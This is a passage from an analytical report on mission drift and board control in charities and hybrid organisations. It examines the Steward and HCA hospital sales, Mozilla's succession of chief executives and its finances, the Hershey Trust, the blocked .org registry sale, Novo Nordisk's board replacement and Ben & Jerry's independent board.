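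The net effect of a sale is hard to judge, as a hypothetical example shows. A hospital with $1 billion in annual expenses gives $50 million a year in free care and sells for $1 billion. The new owner cuts free care to $45 million, while the foundation spends 5% of its assets, or $50 million a year, on grants. Charitable spending almost doubles, to $95 million a year. But if the buyer expects an 8% return, it needs $80 million a year from the hospital. Whatever existing profits and efficiency gains don't cover has to come from patients, insurers or staff, and a count of grants and free care would miss the resulting higher prices or fewer nurses.

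A struggling charity may leave little money for a foundation, because lenders and pension funds have to be paid first. The places that most need something to replace their charitable hospital may therefore get the smallest foundations.

### Caritas Christi after the conditions expired

Caritas Christi was a Catholic hospital system that served low-income communities around Boston. In 2010 the Archdiocese of Boston sold it to Cerberus Capital Management, a private equity firm, which renamed it Steward. Private equity firms buy companies largely with borrowed money and try to sell them at a profit within a few years.

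The Massachusetts attorney general, Martha Coakley, approved the sale with conditions. Cerberus promised to invest $400 million in the hospitals over four years and took on the system's pension obligations. It also accepted oversight by the attorney general until 2015 and temporary limits on selling or closing hospitals.

*Hospital Ownership and Financial Stability* (La France, Batt and Appelbaum, 2021) describes what happened next at Steward. In 2012 it was among the best performers in a federal programme for coordinating the care of Medicare patients, but its scores later slipped and it left the programme. In 2016, after the oversight had ended, Steward sold the property of most of its hospitals for $1.25 billion. The hospitals then had to pay rent on buildings they had owned, under long leases that La France and colleagues describe as inflated. Cerberus paid itself almost $500 million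 of the proceeds in dividends, and the rest went towards buying 27 hospitals in nine states within three years.

By 2019 Steward's Massachusetts hospitals had the worst finances of any system in the state. Cerberus left in 2020 in a deal that made Steward's doctors the owners and left them with the debt. Steward filed for bankruptcy in May 2024. That August it closed Carney Hospital, one of the six it had bought from the archdiocese, and another Massachusetts hospital it had acquired later. Norwood Hospital, another of the six, had been closed since a flood in 2020. Nonprofit systems took over the other four in 2024 with financial support from the state. In January 2025 Massachusetts passed a law that gave regulators more power over private equity investors in health care and limited hospitals' ability to lease their main campuses from real estate investment trusts.

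The timing suggests that the conditions restrained Steward while they lasted. La France and colleagues note that private equity firms typically aim to sell a company after three to five years, so a five-year condition ended at about the time the owner would want its money back. A shortage of money does not explain the dividends, since a hospital system that needs cash has no reason to give its owner almost $500 million. The property sale seems to have resulted more from the owner's aims than from the financial pressure Caritas faced in 2010.

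It is less certain that a different owner would have saved all six hospitals. La France and colleagues compared Steward with Montefiore, a nonprofit system in the Bronx that also served poor communities. Montefiore expanded slowly within one region, borrowed little and was financially strong in 2019. But the researchers acknowledge that two cases cannot establish cause, and Montefiore did not start in the same position as Caritas. If Coakley had refused the sale, some of the hospitals might have closed in 2011 instead of 2024. The conditions gave the hospitals more time, but after those conditions expired, they could not stop Cerberus from selling the buildings and loading the hospitals with debt.

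### Mission Health under HCA

The conditions on Mission's sale are still in force, so the dispute there is over what they mean. Dogwood was set up to make grants, but it also has to police the largest hospital in its region because it has the first right to enforce the conditions. If the attorney general thinks Dogwood has failed to act, he must notify it and wait 40 days before suing on its behalf.

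Stein sued in December 2023, claiming that HCA had in effect discontinued some emergency and cancer services. He argued that HCA had to keep the listed services at 2019 levels or better, and that a service too poor for patients to use counts as discontinued. HCA replied that it had promised only not to eliminate a service completely. According to Jones in *HCA, Responding to Stein Lawsuit, Says it Never Committed to Quality Care*, HCA told the court that the contract was "silent as to the quantity or quality of services required".

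The difference matters most for cancer care. After an independent group of cancer doctors ended its contract with Mission Hospital and another specialist resigned, the number of new cancer patients seen by the hospital's own oncologists fell from 128 in December 2022 to 10 in December 2023. That 92% fall is a breach on Stein's reading, but on HCA's, seeing even one patient would be enough to comply. HCA also cited at least four adults it had treated for complex blood cancers as evidence that it still provided this service, but the state called those cases emergency exceptions.

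The contract required emergency services "generally consistent" with the hospital's existing trauma programme, whose standards allow no more than two intensive care patients per nurse. Two employees testified that three patients per nurse had become common. The chief nursing officer at the time said the hospital had exceeded the limit fewer than four times a month in 2023. The judge, Julianna Theall Earp, observed that even this might not count as "generally consistent".

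Earp ruled on 27 July 2026 that a trial would have to settle the meaning of "shall not discontinue", because the evidence from the negotiations supported both sides. She rejected HCA's argument that it only had to supply rooms, equipment and staff for any doctor who chose to use them, and held that it must make the services themselves available. She threw out a claim about gaps in ear, nose and throat surgery because the attorney general had identified no evidence for it. Harrod's email may come up again at trial, where HCA can argue that the state knew what the contract meant when it approved the sale. The McDowell News' *Judge clears path to trial against HCA* reported that the court had set no trial date.

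The monitor has produced results more quickly, though it has less power. When Stein sued, HCA told WUNC (2023) that the independent monitor's latest review had confirmed its compliance. A different firm, Affiliated Monitors, then took over and has flagged emergency and cancer care in every review since. According to 828newsNOW, its review of 2025 also found that a rehabilitation programme for injured workers had treated nobody after 1 April. The monitor called the programme "functionally discontinued", but HCA said that it could resume if it won new contracts with employers.

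The monitor also found that Mission Hospital had not stayed in good standing with Medicare throughout 2025. Federal inspectors have found patients there in "immediate jeopardy", their most serious category, four times in five years, according to an attorney general's statement quoted in Carolina Journal's *Retiring judge allows Jackson’s Asheville hospital lawsuit to proceed*. The latest finding was in January 2026. The inspectors have no part in the contract dispute, so their findings are stronger evidence of poor care than testimony from either side's witnesses. The findings do not prove a breach, because a hospital can treat patients badly without discontinuing a service.

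Other promises have held up better. The monitor found four smaller hospitals in good standing with Medicare. It dropped its concerns about charity care after HCA made changes, including joining a statewide programme on medical debt. When surgery at Highland-Cashiers Hospital came into question, talks between HCA, Dogwood and the attorney general led HCA to extend its commitment there. Buyers seem to keep a promise more reliably when an outsider can check it by looking at a policy or counting open hospitals. Promises about the quality of care are harder to write and enforce.

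Enforcement is also slow. HCA reports on each calendar year at the end of the following April, and the monitor reviews the report over the next three months, according to Hendersonville Lightning's *Mission monitor says HCA failed to comply with purchase agreement*. Dogwood planned to send HCA formal notice of the 2025 findings by 28 October 2026, almost 19 months after the rehabilitation programme saw its last patient. Dogwood cannot levy fines, according to Business North Carolina's *Mission Hospital’s watchdog pushes for system improvements*. In Carolina Public Press's *Mission Hospital plan of correction*, Dogwood's lawyer, Rachel Ryan, says the only remedy is specific performance, which means making HCA do what it promised. If HCA cuts a service for two years and then has to restore it, it keeps the money it saved.

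The promise on Mission Hospital's services weakens when the ten years end in 2029. HCA must then continue the services unless the hospital lacks the qualified doctors or other clinical staff to provide them. But HCA strongly influences whether such staff want to work there, so if it drives specialists away, it may gain a legal excuse to end their service. A doctor whom HCA recruited to rebuild the cancer programme testified that he could not keep the oncologists he hired, partly because of staffing problems that raised concerns about patient safety.

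In October 2026, HCA went beyond disputing the contract's meaning and challenged the state's authority to enforce it, according to Asheville Watchdog's *7 years after Mission deal, HCA disputes state’s authority* (2026). State senator Julie Mayfield called this "grasping at straws". If the challenge succeeds, Dogwood may be the only party left to enforce the agreement.

### Staff, politics and failing hospitals

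Few states could sustain a case like this one. Earp's ruling lists seven state lawyers. A 2016 survey by the Urban Institute and Columbia Law School counted about 355 full-time-equivalent staff overseeing charities in state offices nationwide, or roughly one for every 3,000 charities. Nearly a third of the offices had less than one full-time position. Those figures are a decade old, but offices that small could hardly review a billion-dollar sale and then monitor the buyer for ten years.

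Making the seller or buyer pay for outside experts and a monitor gives a small office access to accountants and doctors it could not afford to employ. This is only a partial solution because someone in the office still has to read their reports and decide whether to sue. An expert's advice is of little use if nobody acts on it, as happened with Harrod's warning about the contract.

Most attorneys general are also elected, and many go on to seek higher office. Stein was running for governor when he sued HCA, and the company's statement on the lawsuit pointedly called him a candidate, according to Carolina Public Press' *NC attorney general sues HCA for failing to provide promised care*. Suing an unpopular hospital chain loses a candidate few votes. Better evidence of the case's merit is that Stein's successor, Jeff Jackson, continued it after the election (Jones, *New Attorney General Says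 He Will Keep Fighting HCA in Court*) and that Earp let most of it go to trial.

Political incentives may do more harm at the time of the sale than later. An attorney general who approves a deal can immediately announce ten years of guaranteed services, while a vague clause may cause no trouble until someone else holds the office. Stein was still attorney general when the trouble began.

Permanent conditions alone would not solve the problem of expiry. Medicine changes, and a hospital required to offer the same services in 2059 as in 2019 would waste money on some of them. Buyers would also pay less, leaving a smaller foundation funded by the sale. Conditions could instead target the decisions hardest to reverse. Massachusetts might have lost less at Steward if the attorney general had kept a veto over sales of the hospitals' land after the other conditions expired.

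The most serious objection to strict review is that it can deter buyers from rescuing weak hospitals. The hospital studies found that approval laws make takeovers rarer and that financially weak nonprofits close more often in states that have them. Defenders of review can reply that the attorney general may approve a rescue quickly, as happened with Caritas, and that some rescues only postpone closure. But an attorney general has little bargaining power when the alternative is closure, and an owner can later use the threat of closure too. In 2020 Cerberus threatened to close a Pennsylvania hospital unless it received pandemic relief, and it got the money.

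Conversion reviews also miss the kind of change that follows a governance crisis. North Carolina's law applies when a charity disposes of most of its property, so replacing every director does not trigger it. An attorney general can still investigate, but has to learn of the problem from a complaint, a news report or the charity's annual filings. A new board could close a free clinic one year and raise the charity's fees the next without notifying the state.

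## Mozilla from its founding to the 2025 change of chief executive

Mozilla, the charity behind the Firefox web browser, has appointed five chief executives since March 2014 and replaced every director who was then on its company's board. It never sold its main business, so these changes did not require the kind of review that attorneys general give to hospital sales. Mozilla also grew richer throughout, so it is a useful case for separating the effects of new leaders from those of a shortage of money.

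### A charity that lives on its company's income

Brendan Eich and Mitchell Baker founded the Mozilla project in 1998 and the nonprofit Mozilla Foundation in 2003, according to Mozilla's *FAQ on CEO Resignation*. In 2005 the Foundation set up a company, the Mozilla Corporation, to develop Firefox and earn money from it. The Foundation owns the whole company, and its board chooses the company's directors, according to Safekipedia's *Mozilla Corporation*. That board also fills its own vacancies. Because no outsider holds shares in the company, the Foundation doesn't need special voting rights like those of the OpenAI Foundation.

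Firefox is free, and the company earns most of its revenue from royalties that search engines pay to be the browser's default. In 2025 Eric Muhlheim, the company's chief financial officer, told a court that Firefox brought in about 90% of the company's revenue and that Google supplied about 85% of that, or roughly three-quarters of the total. Google is also Mozilla's largest competitor, and its Chrome browser displaced Firefox.

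In 2023 the Foundation received $18.6 million in royalties from the company and other Mozilla entities, and $7.8 million from the public, other foundations and governments, according to Mozilla. About 70% of its income therefore came from within its own group. The Foundation can replace the company's directors, but telling them to turn down profitable work might reduce its own income.

In 2014 Mozilla described itself as committed to a single cause, "keeping the Web free and open". Firefox funds that cause and also serves it directly, because the maker of a popular browser can influence how websites work. Mozilla is therefore close to what Wolf and Mair call an integrated hybrid, and counting its grants would leave out most of its work.

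### Brendan Eich's ten days

The company's board made Eich chief executive on 24 March 2014. Critics soon pointed out that in 2008 he had given $1,000 to the campaign for Proposition 8, a ballot measure that banned same-sex marriage in California. CREDO, a phone company that funds progressive groups, started a petition for his resignation, and the dating site OkCupid asked its users to boycott Mozilla. Eich resigned on 3 April.

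Mozilla denies that anyone forced Eich out, saying that the board offered him another senior post and that fewer than ten employees called for him to go. In *The Last Two Weeks*, Baker (2014) recalled that Eich phoned her on 1 April to say he was resigning. She supported the decision because the protests were still growing and employees were receiving death threats. Her public statement on the day he left included "we haven't stayed true to ourselves" (Mozilla, 2014). Baker wrote a week later that she had meant to apologise for Mozilla's slowness to engage with the public, not for having kept Eich so long, as some readers had thought.

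Three directors left Mozilla's board in the week Eich was appointed. Gruber (2014) quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that Gary Kovacs and John Lilly, both former chief executives of Mozilla, and Ellen Siminoff, who ran an education company, resigned over the choice of Eich. According to TechSpot's summary of the same report, they had wanted an outsider with mobile industry experience. Mozilla replied that two of the three had already planned to leave, one of them at the end of the search regardless of who was chosen (The Register: *Mozilla DENIES reported claims of board rift over new chief Eich*, 2014).

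These accounts conflict less than they appear to. Mozilla denied that anyone left because of Eich's beliefs, but the *Journal* had not reported that they did. Mozilla said Lilly's departure had nothing to do with Eich's beliefs but gave no reason for it. Lilly may well have left because he thought Eich was the wrong person to run the business.

The size of the board gives some support to Mozilla's version. The *Journal* counted six directors, including Katharina Borchert, but Mozilla says she filled one of the vacancies after Eich's appointment. In that case, the board had five directors when it chose him, and three of them left. If all three had firmly opposed him, they had the majority to block him, so either some of them accepted him reluctantly or some were leaving anyway.

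In April, the remaining directors appointed Chris Beard, who had first joined Mozilla in 2004, as interim chief executive, and he also took a seat on the board. UPI (2014) reported that he had worked at the venture capital firm Greylock Partners, as had Lilly and Reid Hoffman, one of the directors who stayed. The board said it would use the crisis to expand Mozilla's leadership. In July, Mozilla announced that the board had made Beard's appointment permanent after considering internal and external candidates.

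Mozilla was not short of money during this governance crisis. The Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Audited Financials 2014* shows that royalties rose from $306 million in 2013 to $323 million in 2014. The two sides had not disagreed about the open web either. There is little sign that Mozilla changed direction over the next few years, which suggests that replacing most of a board is not enough to cause drift. In November 2014 the company replaced Google with Yahoo as Firefox's default search engine in the United States, which made it less dependent on Google until it switched back in 2017. It also gave up on Firefox OS, its mobile phone operating system, which had attracted few buyers.

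Baker's presence limits the conclusions this episode supports. She had led Mozilla from the start and remained its chair, much as Jeremy Hockenstein stayed at Digital Divide Data throughout its troubles. When the new directors joined, Mozilla's founder was still there to explain its purpose.

### Layoffs, an interim chief and an advertising company

Baker succeeded Beard as chief executive in 2020. That August the company cut about 250 jobs, roughly a quarter of its staff, and Baker blamed the pandemic's effect on revenue. The loss of income she feared did not last. The group's net assets rose from $843 million at the end of 2020 to $1,054 million a year later, according to the Mozilla Foundation's accounts. The layoffs can explain only part of this. If each job had cost $200,000 a year, the cuts would have saved $50 million, about a quarter of the increase.

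In February 2024 Baker handed over to Laura Chambers, who had sat on the company's board for three years. Chambers told Fortune (2024) that she would not seek the permanent job because she planned to move back to Australia that year. She nevertheless ran the company until December 2025, and made or oversaw several decisions that critics regard as drift.

In June 2024 Mozilla bought Anonym, which helps advertisers measure whether their advertisements work without revealing who saw them. Two of Anonym's founders, Brad Smallwood and Graham Mudd, had held senior advertising jobs at Meta, the owner of Facebook. The purchase is hard to judge. Advertising pays for much of the web, so a more private way of measuring it could protect far more people than Firefox does. But the purchase also gave Mozilla a second set of customers, advertisers, who want to know more about the users it is known for protecting.

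The Foundation made its own cuts in November 2024, laying off 30% of its staff and dropping its advocacy division, according to a TechCrunch headline shared by BohwaZ, a commentator on Mozilla's finances. By then it had a new executive director, Nabiha Syed, who had previously run The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom that investigates technology companies. Her background makes it harder to attribute the cuts to a leader's commercial priorities.

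In February 2025 Mozilla published terms of use for Firefox that appeared to give it a broad licence over anything users typed into the browser. It also removed a promise never to sell their personal data. After an outcry, Mozilla rewrote the licence within days but did not restore the promise. It explained that some state laws define "selling" so broadly that they cover data it shares with advertising partners. The removal may have reflected legal caution more than a change in conduct, but it also shows that Mozilla's advertising business had made a simple promise difficult to keep.

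### The double bottom line

Anthony Enzor-DeMeo became chief executive in December 2025. He had joined Mozilla the year before to manage Firefox, after working in property, finance and online shopping. He said he would judge the company by a "double bottom line" of mission and money.

Mozilla's annual report, published in January 2026, sets both mission and financial goals. The mission goals are that people should have easy access to open artificial intelligence (AI), and that every Mozilla product should offer trustworthy AI or none. The financial goals are for responsible technology companies to succeed and for Mozilla's own income to become more varied. Mozilla planned to spend about $650 million in 2026, roughly 80% of it on core products such as Firefox and the email program Thunderbird. The other 20% would go to AI products, investments in start-ups, grants and community programmes.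 The plan gives no separate figures for these, so it does not show how much Mozilla meant to give away.

The company has spent 2026 trying to win users back and find new customers. The head of Firefox told Moore, in *Striking the right balance* (2026), that users differ in what they expect from a browser. Firefox's AI features are optional. In late September the company unveiled the browser's most ambitious redesign since 2021, according to BDM's *Nous devons donner aux internautes une raison de redécouvrir Firefox* (2026). In October it launched a version of Firefox for organisations that want to rely less on a few large suppliers (Mozilla, *Introducing Firefox Enterprise*, 2026). It has also dropped smaller ventures. OpenNET's *Mozilla сворачивает проект Solo* (2026) reports that Solo, a website builder with about 54,000 users, was to close on 30 November.

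### What the figures show

The table gives the main figures. Royalties and net assets come from the audited accounts, including the Mozilla Foundation's for 2022 and 2023. Firefox's share of all browsing is a rough estimate from Faster Than Normal's *The Deal That Built the Cathedral*, and its share on desktop computers comes from TechSpot's *Firefox has an ambitious new roadmap* (2026).

| Measure | Figures by year |
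|---|---|
| Royalties, mostly from search engines | $306 million (2013), $323 million (2014), $528 million (2021), $510 million (2022), $495 million (2023) |
| Search royalties as a share of revenue | 86% (2022) |
| Google's share of the company's revenue | About three-quarters (2025 testimony) |
| Net assets | $255 million (2013), $267 million (2014), $843 million (2020), $1,054 million (2021), $1,198 million (2022), $1,336 million (2023) |
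| Firefox's share of all browsing | Nearly 30% (2009), about 3% (2024) |
| Firefox's share of desktop browsing | 5.9% (May 2025), 3.8% (May 2026) |
| Foundation's spending on its main programmes | $26 million (2023) |

Mozilla has more money and far fewer users than it did in 2014. That year it claimed over half a billion users, and its royalties came to about 65 cents for each. Its 2023 royalties come to about $2.50 for each of the roughly 200 million monthly Firefox users it now reports. The two user counts may not measure quite the same thing, but the gap between them is too large for that to explain it all.

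The Libre News points out that the audited accounts combine the Foundation with its businesses, which makes it hard to tell which of them earned or spent the money. The four signs of drift should therefore be examined separately.

Mozilla has changed how it describes its purpose. It still invokes its manifesto, which is about the internet, but the mission half of its double bottom line is about AI and does not mention the web. Grimes and colleagues would call this abstracting, since a purpose such as making technology serve people covers both the old work and the new. In 2014 Mozilla said it took no stands on issues outside its manifesto, but by 2023 the Foundation was supporting people who worked on AI and climate justice. No search engine was paying for that support, so commercial pressure cannot explain every change in Mozilla's stated purpose.

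In 2023 the Mozilla group added $138 million to its net assets, more than five times what the Foundation spent on its main programmes. The annual report shows a similar ratio since 2020, with $620 million in asset growth and $125 million for philanthropic programmes. This is mission drift if Firefox is only a way to fund the charity's grants and campaigns, because Mozilla spends little on them for such a rich organisation. If building an independent browser is itself charitable work, most of Mozilla's spending still serves its mission.

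Firefox serves fewer than half as many people as Mozilla claimed in 2014. Its users left for other browsers; Mozilla did not turn them away, unlike the microfinance lenders that moved on to wealthier borrowers. The decline is therefore more a failure to carry out the mission than a departure from it. The harm may be just as great, though, because a browser with 3% of the market has little influence over how websites work.

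**Control.** The Foundation still chooses the company's board, and no investor has gained the right to a seat. But three former Foundation directors now help manage the group they used to oversee. According to Mozilla, Amy Keating sat on the Foundation's board from 2023 to 2026 and is now chief operating officer of the whole group. Raffi Krikorian, who joined that board in 2023, is the group's chief technology officer, and another former Foundation director runs its venture fund. Mark Surman, the group's president, also sits on the company's board. They all know the charity well, which is useful, but a director who may later want an executive job has a reason not to antagonize the executives.

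### New leaders or a shrinking browser

One reading of this history is that new leaders changed Mozilla's goals, and the biographies Mozilla publishes lend this some support. Half of the company's eight-member executive team once worked at Meta, including the head of Firefox, Ajit Varma, who was in charge of making money from WhatsApp. The chief executive and the chief operating officer both came from Roofstock, a property company. People with such careers may see advertising as a normal source of income, while an earlier generation would have seen it as a threat.

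Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, started at Mozilla as an intern in 2008, and several of the vice-presidents of engineering have been there for over a decade. Five of the company's six directors have business careers, as did most of its directors in 2014. But the board no longer includes Baker, who was the last director who had helped to found Mozilla.

The dates better fit the other reading, that Mozilla adapted to the decline of its product and its dependence on one payer. Firefox's share peaked in 2009, five years before the Eich crisis. The Foundation had made trustworthy AI its overall focus by 2023, before Chambers or Enzor-DeMeo took over. Subscriptions and advertising brought in $76 million in 2022, two years before the purchase of Anonym. That income fell to $65 million in 2023, which gave any chief executive a reason to look for more.

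Even a nonprofit with large reserves can face this kind of pressure. In August 2024 a federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, and the government then asked him to ban the payments on which Mozilla relies. If Mozilla had lost three-quarters of a $600 million income and kept spending $650 million a year, its reserves of about $1.4 billion would have lasted less than three years. Muhlheim testified against a ban, and Mozilla argued that it would weaken the independent browsers that compete with Google. The argument has merit, since Firefox has the only widely used browser engine that neither an advertising giant nor a device maker controls. But it also meant that a charity founded to challenge a monopoly was asking a court to let a monopolist keep paying it. Theories of dependence on a funder would predict this regardless of who sat on the board.

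Thunderbird offers a small test of whether Mozilla could have relied on its users' money instead of royalties, because it belongs to the same Foundation but depends heavily on donations. Its yearly revenue has grown from $700,000 to over $12 million since 2017, and it has about 20 million users, so it earns roughly 60 cents per user. At that rate, Firefox's 200 million users would provide $120 million a year, about a quarter of Mozilla's 2023 royalties. Mozilla could survive on that, but it would have to be much smaller and might not be able to maintain a browser engine.

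In its defence, Mozilla says it has always worked this way. It says it succeeded against an earlier monopoly by building an ecosystem, rather than by becoming a significant player in the browser market, and that it is now doing the same for AI. It has invested in more than 50 companies and describes itself as part of a "rebel alliance" against the largest technology firms. The claim about its past is doubtful, because Firefox once had nearly 30% of the market and much of Mozilla's influence came from those users. Mozilla also has an interest in playing down market share while it is losing it. Its defence of the reserves is stronger, because a charity that could survive for years without its main funder is better able to refuse that funder's demands.

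Adaptation explains most of Mozilla's direction, since nearly every part of it began before the leaders whom critics blame took over. It does not explain why the group spent so little of its growing wealth on the Foundation's programmes. In 2023 Mozilla could have doubled that spending and still added over $110 million to its net assets. Successive leaders chose to save instead, and Baker, the founder, was in charge for most of that time.

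In September 2025, the judge barred exclusive contracts but allowed Google to keep paying for default placement, which relieved some of the financial pressure on Mozilla. If the Foundation made its cuts because it feared losing that money, it can now afford to rebuild its advocacy staff. Its annual report still lists advocacy as part of its work.

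## Four other organisations and who held power over their boards

The Mozilla Foundation can choose its company's directors without outside approval. At four other organisations, outsiders used their power over the board or its plans. Pennsylvania's attorney general helped remake the board of the Hershey Trust. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, refused to let a charity sell the .org registry. The Novo Nordisk Foundation replaced most of the board of the drug company it controls. At Ben & Jerry's, new rules introduced under a corporate owner removed the chair of the board responsible for protecting the ice cream maker's social mission.

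### The Hershey Trust and the attorney general

The Hershey Trust supports a boarding school for poor children in Hershey, Pennsylvania, with money from the chocolate maker Milton Hershey. Just Food put the trust's endowment in 2002 at $5.4 billion for nearly 1,300 pupils, or about $4 million per pupil. But over half of the endowment was in shares of one company, Hershey Foods, in which the trust held 77% of the votes. If those shares made up 55% of the endowment and lost half their value, the endowment would shrink by more than a quarter.

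In July 2002 the trust told the company's executives to seek bids. Members of the trust's board said the staff of the attorney general, Mike Fisher, had prompted this. According to PRovoke Media, Fisher was looking into conflicts of interest, and board members left a meeting with his staff believing that the trust was failing its duty to the pupils by not diversifying. But once the plan was public, Fisher sued to stop it. Convenience Store News' *Judge Restrains Sale of Hershey* reports his argument that lost jobs and taxes could devastate the area, where about 6,200 people worked for the company. A judge halted the sale. The chewing gum maker Wrigley bid about $12 billion, but the trust abandoned the sale in September.

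Fisher's argument was about the town, but the trust's beneficiary was the school. A sale at a fair price would have left the pupils with as much money in safer investments, so it is hard to call the plan mission drift. One could answer that the school depends on the town, and that a founder who built both would have wanted both to thrive. But local workers, unlike the pupils, could vote, and Fisher was the Republican candidate for governor that November, as Education Week (2002) noted.

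The judge lifted the ban once there was no longer a sale to prevent, but called in the same opinion for a "reconstituting" of the trust, according to PLANSPONSOR. Fisher then announced that ten of the 17 directors would leave. Progressive Grocer's *Hershey Trust Reorganizes Board* reports that they included the seven who had voted for a sale in both March and September. Four new directors joined the seven who stayed, making a board of 11. Just Food lists LeRoy Zimmerman, a former state attorney general, and Richard Lenny, the chief executive of Hershey Foods, among the new directors.

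Lenny's appointment put him on the board of his own company's controlling shareholder and gave him a vote on any future sale, even though his job might depend on the result. Outsiders can rarely see how a charity selects its directors, but in this case the official who had fought the sale announced a board that included none of the sale's consistent supporters.

The trust promised Fisher that it would not sell control of the company without a court's approval. By 2016 the company made up more than two-thirds of the trust's investments, according to Fortune (2016). That figure may not cover the same assets as the 2002 figure, and a holding can grow simply because its price has risen. Still, the risk that had led the trust to consider a sale was at least as large in 2016.

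Trouble continued under the new board. In 2013 the trust signed a reform agreement with the state after newspapers reported accusations of excessive pay and breaches of duty. The Hershey Trust Company stressed at the time that the state had not found enough evidence to establish a breach. In 2016 the trust fired its executive vice-president, who had pleaded guilty to wire fraud over campaign contributions. It also fired its chief compliance officer after a letter he wrote about feuds at the trust became public.

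A second agreement that July required five of the ten directors to leave by the end of 2017. FOX43 (2016) reports that the trust company set its directors' pay at $110,000 a year. The trust also had to give the attorney general 30 days' notice, with a résumé, before electing anyone new. Another director had already resigned and the board was to grow to 13, so nine seats were open. Fortune quoted Bill Brill, a former member of the school's alumni board, who expected that directors with financial backgrounds would want to pursue a very good offer for the company. The trust had recruited local people in 2002, when people feared a sale. Choosing financiers in 2016 could have made a sale more likely even if no individual director changed their mind.

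Neither agreement gave the school and the trust company separate boards. The same 17 people ran both in 2002, and Nonprofit Issues' *PA OAG Reaches New Agreement With Trustees of Hershey School* points out that the two boards were still identical in 2016, although managing investments and educating children are very different jobs.

### The .org sale and ICANN's veto

The Internet Society, a nonprofit that promotes internet access, owns the Public Interest Registry, which manages web addresses ending in .org, including those of many charities. In November 2019 the society agreed to sell the registry to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm, for $1.13 billion. Like the Hershey Trust, the society wanted to exchange a business for an endowment. According to iTnews' *ICANN nixes ISOC .org deal with private equity firm Ethos Capital*, former ICANN executives ran the firm, and registrants feared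 large price rises.

The sale would have turned the registry into a for-profit company and, according to Financier Worldwide's *Ethos Capital's $1bn .org domain name purchase blocked* (2020), left it owing $360 million. At an assumed rate of 7%, interest would be about $25 million a year, or roughly $2.40 for each of the over 10.5 million .org names the registry managed. Few charities would notice that amount, but they would have helped pay for the purchase of their own registry.

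The deal might have helped the society's mission. Spending 5% of the proceeds each year would have given the society over $56 million for its work, and its stated purpose would not have changed. The people who used the registry would have lost out, much as a hospital's patients do when its sale enriches a foundation.

The registry's contracts with ICANN required ICANN's consent to a change of control. In December 2019 ICANN said that it "does not have the authority" to act on the matter, according to Silicon UK's *ICANN Halts .Org Sale To Private Equity Group*, but it sent the registry three sets of questions over the next four months. The registry answered them and offered a revised draft of promises to serve the public interest. On 30 April 2020 ICANN's board refused consent. The board said the sale would create "unacceptable uncertainty" over the future of the third-largest registry of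 its kind (Nonprofit Quarterly, 2020), and it objected to the registry giving up its public-interest character.

California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, had objected to the sale in the meantime. He supervises ICANN because it is a California nonprofit. Domain Name Wire (2020) suggested that ICANN may have weighed fighting Ethos in court against fighting Becerra. The reasons ICANN gave are sensible, but nobody outside its board can tell whether it would have vetoed the sale without his intervention.

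ICANN could block the sale, but it had no power over who sat on the Internet Society's board. The directors who had agreed to the deal stayed in place after ICANN refused it, and the society's chief executive, Andrew Sullivan, wrote in *Our Work to Make the Internet for Everyone Marches On* (2020) that he was disappointed. ICANN also left open the possibility of a new request if a Pennsylvania court approved the registry's conversion.

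Ethos called the rejection of the buyout a "dangerous precedent", according to Murphy (2020). The complaint has some merit, because a seller can hardly plan a deal when the body that can block it asserts that authority only partway through. However, removing a buyer that had already taken over the registry and borrowed against it would have been much harder than blocking the sale.

### The Novo Nordisk Foundation and its drug company

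The Novo Nordisk Foundation, a Danish grant-making charity, itself used its power over the board of Novo Nordisk, which makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy. The foundation controls the company through Novo Holdings, a holding company, and has a majority of the votes. On 21 October 2025 Novo Nordisk announced that Helge Lund, its chair, would leave along with the vice-chair and five independent directors.

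They had disagreed with the foundation about how much of the board to replace. In a statement reproduced by Pharmaceutical Executive (2025), the board said it had proposed to add a few people with new skills and keep some continuity, while the foundation wanted a "more extensive reconfiguration". Because the foundation could outvote everyone else, the directors called a shareholders' meeting and stood down, which settled the dispute before the meeting took place.

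On 14 November, shareholders elected Lars Rebien Sørensen as chair, along with three other new directors. A fifth candidate, Mikael Dolsten, had dropped out. Five of the 12 previous directors kept their seats, as Novo Nordisk (2025) had announced. One was Kasim Kutay, whom the company does not class as independent. Employees had elected the other four, so their seats did not depend on the foundation's votes.

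Almost all the directors elected by shareholders changed, but this moved control towards the foundation and did not alter the foundation's own purpose or board. The stated disagreement was about renewing the business, in which the foundation has a strong interest because its wealth depends on it. The intervention shows that a charity can replace a company's board quickly, but not that it will use this power to make the company more charitable.

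Sørensen's career shows how close the foundation and the company now are. He was Novo Nordisk's chief executive from 2000 to 2016 and chaired Novo Holdings from 2018 until Lars Green, who also sits on the foundation's board, replaced him. People who know the company this well can supervise it better than strangers, but they may find it harder to put the foundation's interests first when the two conflict, for example over whether the company should pay a dividend that would fund grants or keep the money for research.

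According to BioSpace, Sørensen told investors that this was "not at all" the kind of governance the foundation wanted in future, and that he meant to stay for two to three years. If he leaves by late 2028 and independent directors then hold most of the shareholder-elected seats, the intervention will look temporary. If the foundation's people remain in charge, the change in its control will be lasting, though it is debatable whether greater control by a charity counts as drift.

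### Ben & Jerry's and its commercial owners

When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's for $326 million in 2000, the deal created an independent board to protect the company's social mission. Although Ben & Jerry's is a company rather than a hybrid nonprofit, this kind of board faces the same problem as a charity's board, but more acutely, because the owner it may need to resist controls all the money.

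Ben & Jerry's board looks after the social mission and the integrity of the brand but does not run the business. The company's page *How We're Structured* describes the board as "not a governing body in the conventional sense". The deal with Unilever also let two directors sue Unilever, at Unilever's expense, if Unilever broke the agreement, according to Food Online (2000).

The relationship began to break down in 2021, after the company announced that it would withdraw its products from the occupied West Bank. Unilever then arranged for a local licensee to keep selling the ice cream there. In July 2022 the board voted 5–2 to sue, and Fortune (2022) reports that Unilever's two appointees voted against. The two sides settled that year, but in November 2024 Ben & Jerry's sued again. It accused Unilever of blocking statements about Gaza and criticism of Donald Trump, and later of forcing out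 its chief executive. Unilever denies censorship and says he resigned voluntarily.

In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. About a week later, Ben & Jerry's introduced a retroactive nine-year limit on directors' terms. The limit removed the chair, Anuradha Mittal, who had joined the board in 2007 (BNN Bloomberg, 2025), and ended two other directors' terms. By late January 2026 six of the eight directors had gone, according to Bloomberg's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026), and the two who remained had links to Magnum or Unilever.

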